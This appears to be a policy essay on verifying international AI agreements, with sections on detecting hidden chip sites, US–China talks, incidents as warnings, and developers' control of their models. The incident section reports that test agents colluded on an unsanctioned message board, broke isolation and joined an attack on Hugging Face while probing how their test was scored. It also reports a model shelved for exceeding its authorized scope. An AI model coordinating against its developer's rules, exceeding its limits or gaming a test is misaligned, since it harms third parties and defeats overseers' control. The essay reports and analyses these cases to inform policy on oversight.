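A meter is useful only at a site that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concludes that undeclared sites are the weak point. Inspectors can shut down a monitored data center as a last resort, and they can track new chips because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and the equipment for producing them. But they first have to find existing chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

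Site sizes here are given in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Satellites and other methods can therefore find most sites down to about 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. If the operator is hiding the site, even 100,000 chips might escape notice, though hiding that many would be difficult.

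Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit on training, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the site would reach the lowest limit in three days but would need almost eight years to reach the highest. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the highest limit in about nine and a half months. Inspectors who take a year to find a hidden site could enforce the highest limit against the smaller site but not the larger one.

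*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that a developer might also cheat by dividing a training run among several small, innocent-looking data centers instead of using one large site. A limit that is safe today may also be too high once algorithms improve. One response is to restrict the research that improves them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including methods for finding secret research projects.

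### What changes if cheating comes to light in weeks?

Katzke and Futerman's game can show how much detection an agreement needs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose that racing alone is worth 12, so a country that could cheat without being caught would do so. Let d be the chance that its rival discovers the secret project in time to respond, after which both countries race. Keeping the agreement is better if

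> 10 > 12(1 − d) + d, or equivalently d > 2/11.

An 18 percent chance of discovery is enough. If racing alone were worth 50, the chance would have to be above 82 percent.

How quickly inspectors find cheating determines which of these standards they can meet. Suppose a secret project takes a year and the rival needs three months to respond, so inspectors have nine months to find it:

| Chance of discovery each month | Average wait | Chance of discovery within nine months |
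|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 months | More than 99 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 months | 61 percent |
| 3 percent | 33 months | 24 percent |

If discovery takes two months on average, the agreement holds for either prize. If it takes nearly three years, the agreement holds only for the smaller one. A faster takeoff makes the inspectors' job harder. If the secret project took only four months, inspectors would have one month to find it, and even the best monitoring in the table would succeed only half the time.

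Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty on the grounds that the prize is enormous, the project would be short, and cheating would be discovered slowly. Each of these makes cheating more attractive, but a government with good evidence that cheating would be discovered quickly could reject his conclusion.

Quick discovery also helps deterrence, because a state has to find a dangerous project before sabotaging it. If discovery takes years, treaties and deterrence both become unreliable, and a government has more reason to race or to build up its own defenses, as Mazarr proposes. The source of the information also affects the choice between a treaty and deterrence, because inspectors and meters need the rival's consent, while spies and satellites don't. A state that can learn enough only with consent can't base its strategy on threats alone, which is part of MIRI's objection to MAIM.

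Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis once inspectors discover a violation. In the example, the response takes three months of the year. If the governments first spent six months arguing about the evidence, inspectors would have only three months to find the project. Even with a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, they would find only 27 percent of projects.

### Is poor verification a fact or a choice?

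Aschenbrenner takes poor verification as a given and concludes that the United States has to win first. Hendrycks and colleagues cite poor verification as a reason against a voluntary moratorium, but they also propose inspections and monitored chips, so they expect it to improve. MIRI wants governments to build verification capacity before they decide on a halt, while Amodei would have outside evaluators build it inside AI companies. Delaney thinks rivals in a standoff would both want to develop verification, since without it each would be tempted to break out of the standoff first. Martin and colleagues' grid doesn't show how much verification could improve on a given timeline.

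Recent technical work mostly supports the view that investment can make verification more feasible. Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research and policy now can make later agreements possible by reducing their cost and the security concerns they raise. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the stronger methods need at least two years of development. A government that expects superintelligence in 18 months may reasonably treat these methods as unavailable, but one that expects it in six years can choose whether to develop them. If it decides not to invest because treaties can't be verified, it makes it more likely that they will remain unverifiable.

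The most ambitious plan to rely on this investment is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, and in it the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that secret projects are difficult to find, and reports that team members had different intuitions about them and remain substantially uncertain.

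Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose company secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### What have the United States and China agreed to check?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue. The governments planned to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither description includes inspections, chip counts or any other way to check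 what the other country is doing.

The aims became more specific in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be a modest first step toward verification, since countries need to agree on what a test result means before they can check each other's results. But sharing a testing method doesn't show that the other country has used it.

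Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an understanding that AI should not carry out major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included it. The understanding is the most specific commitment the two leaders are reported to have made, and one of the hardest to check, because an outsider would find it very hard to confirm that a person had made a decision inside a rival's command center. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons.

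The United States and China are still competing despite their talks. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some broad bans, which would give both countries a commercial reason to develop verification.

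### When does an incident become a warning?

Many conditional plans assume that a warning will come and that governments will respond. For example, a government might plan to race now and stop if AI proves dangerous, or to cooperate now and impose a moratorium later. In *AI 2027*, the ending depends on how a committee responds to a warning, and Martin and colleagues recommend agreeing on triggers in advance. Both recognize that a warning may not produce a response.

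An incident has to pass through four stages before it changes a strategy. It has to occur, somebody has to disclose it, decision-makers have to agree on what it means, and they have to act. Suppose the chance of a serious incident before the decisive period is 80 percent, the chance of disclosure is 70 percent, and the chances of agreement and of an adequate response are 50 percent each, given that the earlier stages have succeeded. The plan to race now and stop later then works with a probability of

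> 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14 percent.

If triggers agreed in advance raised each of the last two chances to 80 percent, the result would be 36 percent, even though an incident would be no more likely.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 passed through these stages at different speeds. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. An independent investigation by METR, published in August, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

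The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on August 26. Disclosure was fairly quick, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own systems. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack, and one with more to hide might not have reported it.

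METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Its findings fit two readings of the incident. One is that a test of hacking ability had poor barriers, which OpenAI could fix by building better ones. The other is that large groups of agents can coordinate against their developer's rules, which supports slowing down until researchers understand why. Amodei's call for slower progress relies on the second reading.

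The responses were limited or hard to attribute to the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training. The White House accord in September added oversight but didn't limit the pace of development. The US–China agreement came after weeks of calls for stricter regulation, which had other causes too. VOA reported that at a summit in November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but said that superintelligence needed watching.

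Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about what a severe incident could do. They cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as evidence that great dangers can bring even rivals together quickly. These examples show that cooperation is possible, but estimating its likelihood would require counting the near misses that changed little. In a VOA interview about military AI, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council predicted that fatal mistakes would recur until a catastrophic one forced a rethink.

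The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help at the disclosure stage. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might mistake the attack for deliberate sabotage. Washington could use the channel to explain promptly that a company had lost control of a test. But it can't do so until the company has identified the agents as its own, and China would have few ways to check the explanation.

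### What is a lead worth if the leader can't use its best model?

Most of the frameworks place the loss of control at or near superintelligence. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winning system can cause a disaster. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to help the leading developer move toward superintelligence, and he wants the developer to use its lead to make superintelligence safe. If the developer can't keep earlier systems within authorized limits, it loses some of that lead before it can use it for this purpose.

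OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. One case doesn't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a more advanced model doesn't always give its developer a larger usable advantage.

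Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival and produces a new model every four months. If it can't use its latest model, it has to rely on one four months older, and its usable lead falls to two months. A six-week pause to investigate would reduce that to less than three weeks. The rival may be slowed too if it learns by copying the leader's models.

A company can keep a model from its customers and still use it for research, but supervision takes time. Suppose a model does research tasks in a tenth of the time a person would need, and checking its work takes another fifth of that time. The overall speed-up is then

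> 1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 3.3.

A rival's weaker model might do the work in a fifth of the original time but be reliable enough that checking takes only a twentieth. The rival's speed-up would be 1 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 4, so it would do research faster despite having the less capable model.

*AI 2027* includes an extreme version of this case, in which OpenBrain temporarily loses its lead by replacing Agent-4 with a safer but less capable system. The story presents this loss as the downside of slowing down. Another interpretation is that OpenBrain's lead was smaller than it looked, because much of it depended on a model the company couldn't trust.

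A government could do better by improving control of the models it already has than by racing as fast as possible. This weakens the recommendation to race and supports Brundage's doubt that safety always slows progress. But a reckless rival may use an unreliable model without checking its work, which will save time until something goes wrong. If the harm falls mostly on others, as it did on Hugging Face, that rival has little reason to stop.

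Poor control has mixed effects on deterrence. If a country can't control its best model, its rivals have less reason to fear that it will use the model to dominate them, but more reason to fear the model itself. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 deterrence strategy and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more such warnings lawmakers needed and calling for a pause.

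### Are these conditions just alignment difficulty and timelines?

One objection is that these three conditions add little to variables already on the list. If alignment were easy, AI systems would stay within their limits, incidents would be rare, and countries would have less to fear from a rival's project. If timelines were long, governments would have time to build verification and learn from warnings. A framework that varied alignment difficulty and timelines, as Martin and colleagues' grid does, would cover most of what matters.

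The objection fails most clearly for verification. If alignment were easy, a rival's secret project would be more useful to that rival, so other countries would still want to find it. Longer timelines give inspectors more time to prepare, but they also give researchers more time to reduce the computing that dangerous AI requires. If that amount halved every year, a limit of 10²⁷ calculations would have to fall to about 10²⁴ after ten years to offer the same protection. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to break the original limit but only three days to break the new one. Verification could therefore become harder on a long timeline unless governments invested early.

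Alignment difficulty affects whether warnings occur much more than it affects what follows them. The same failure could happen inside a company that conceals it or to a victim that reports it within days. Leaders who hear about it could call for a pause or decide that their country needs a faster national program, as Americans did after Sputnik. In *AI 2027*, the same warning leads to both endings.

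The objection is strongest for developers' control of their own systems, because harder alignment makes every kind of control harder. But developers facing the same technical problem can still differ in how well they isolate their agents, how closely they monitor them and how soon they stop a test. Good barriers may contain a misaligned system that isn't very capable, and a well-meaning system can still do damage if its developer sets permissions carelessly. Methods that work on today's models may not work on superintelligence. A strategist who thinks alignment is moderately hard still needs to know which developer is ahead and whether that developer can keep its agents inside a test environment.
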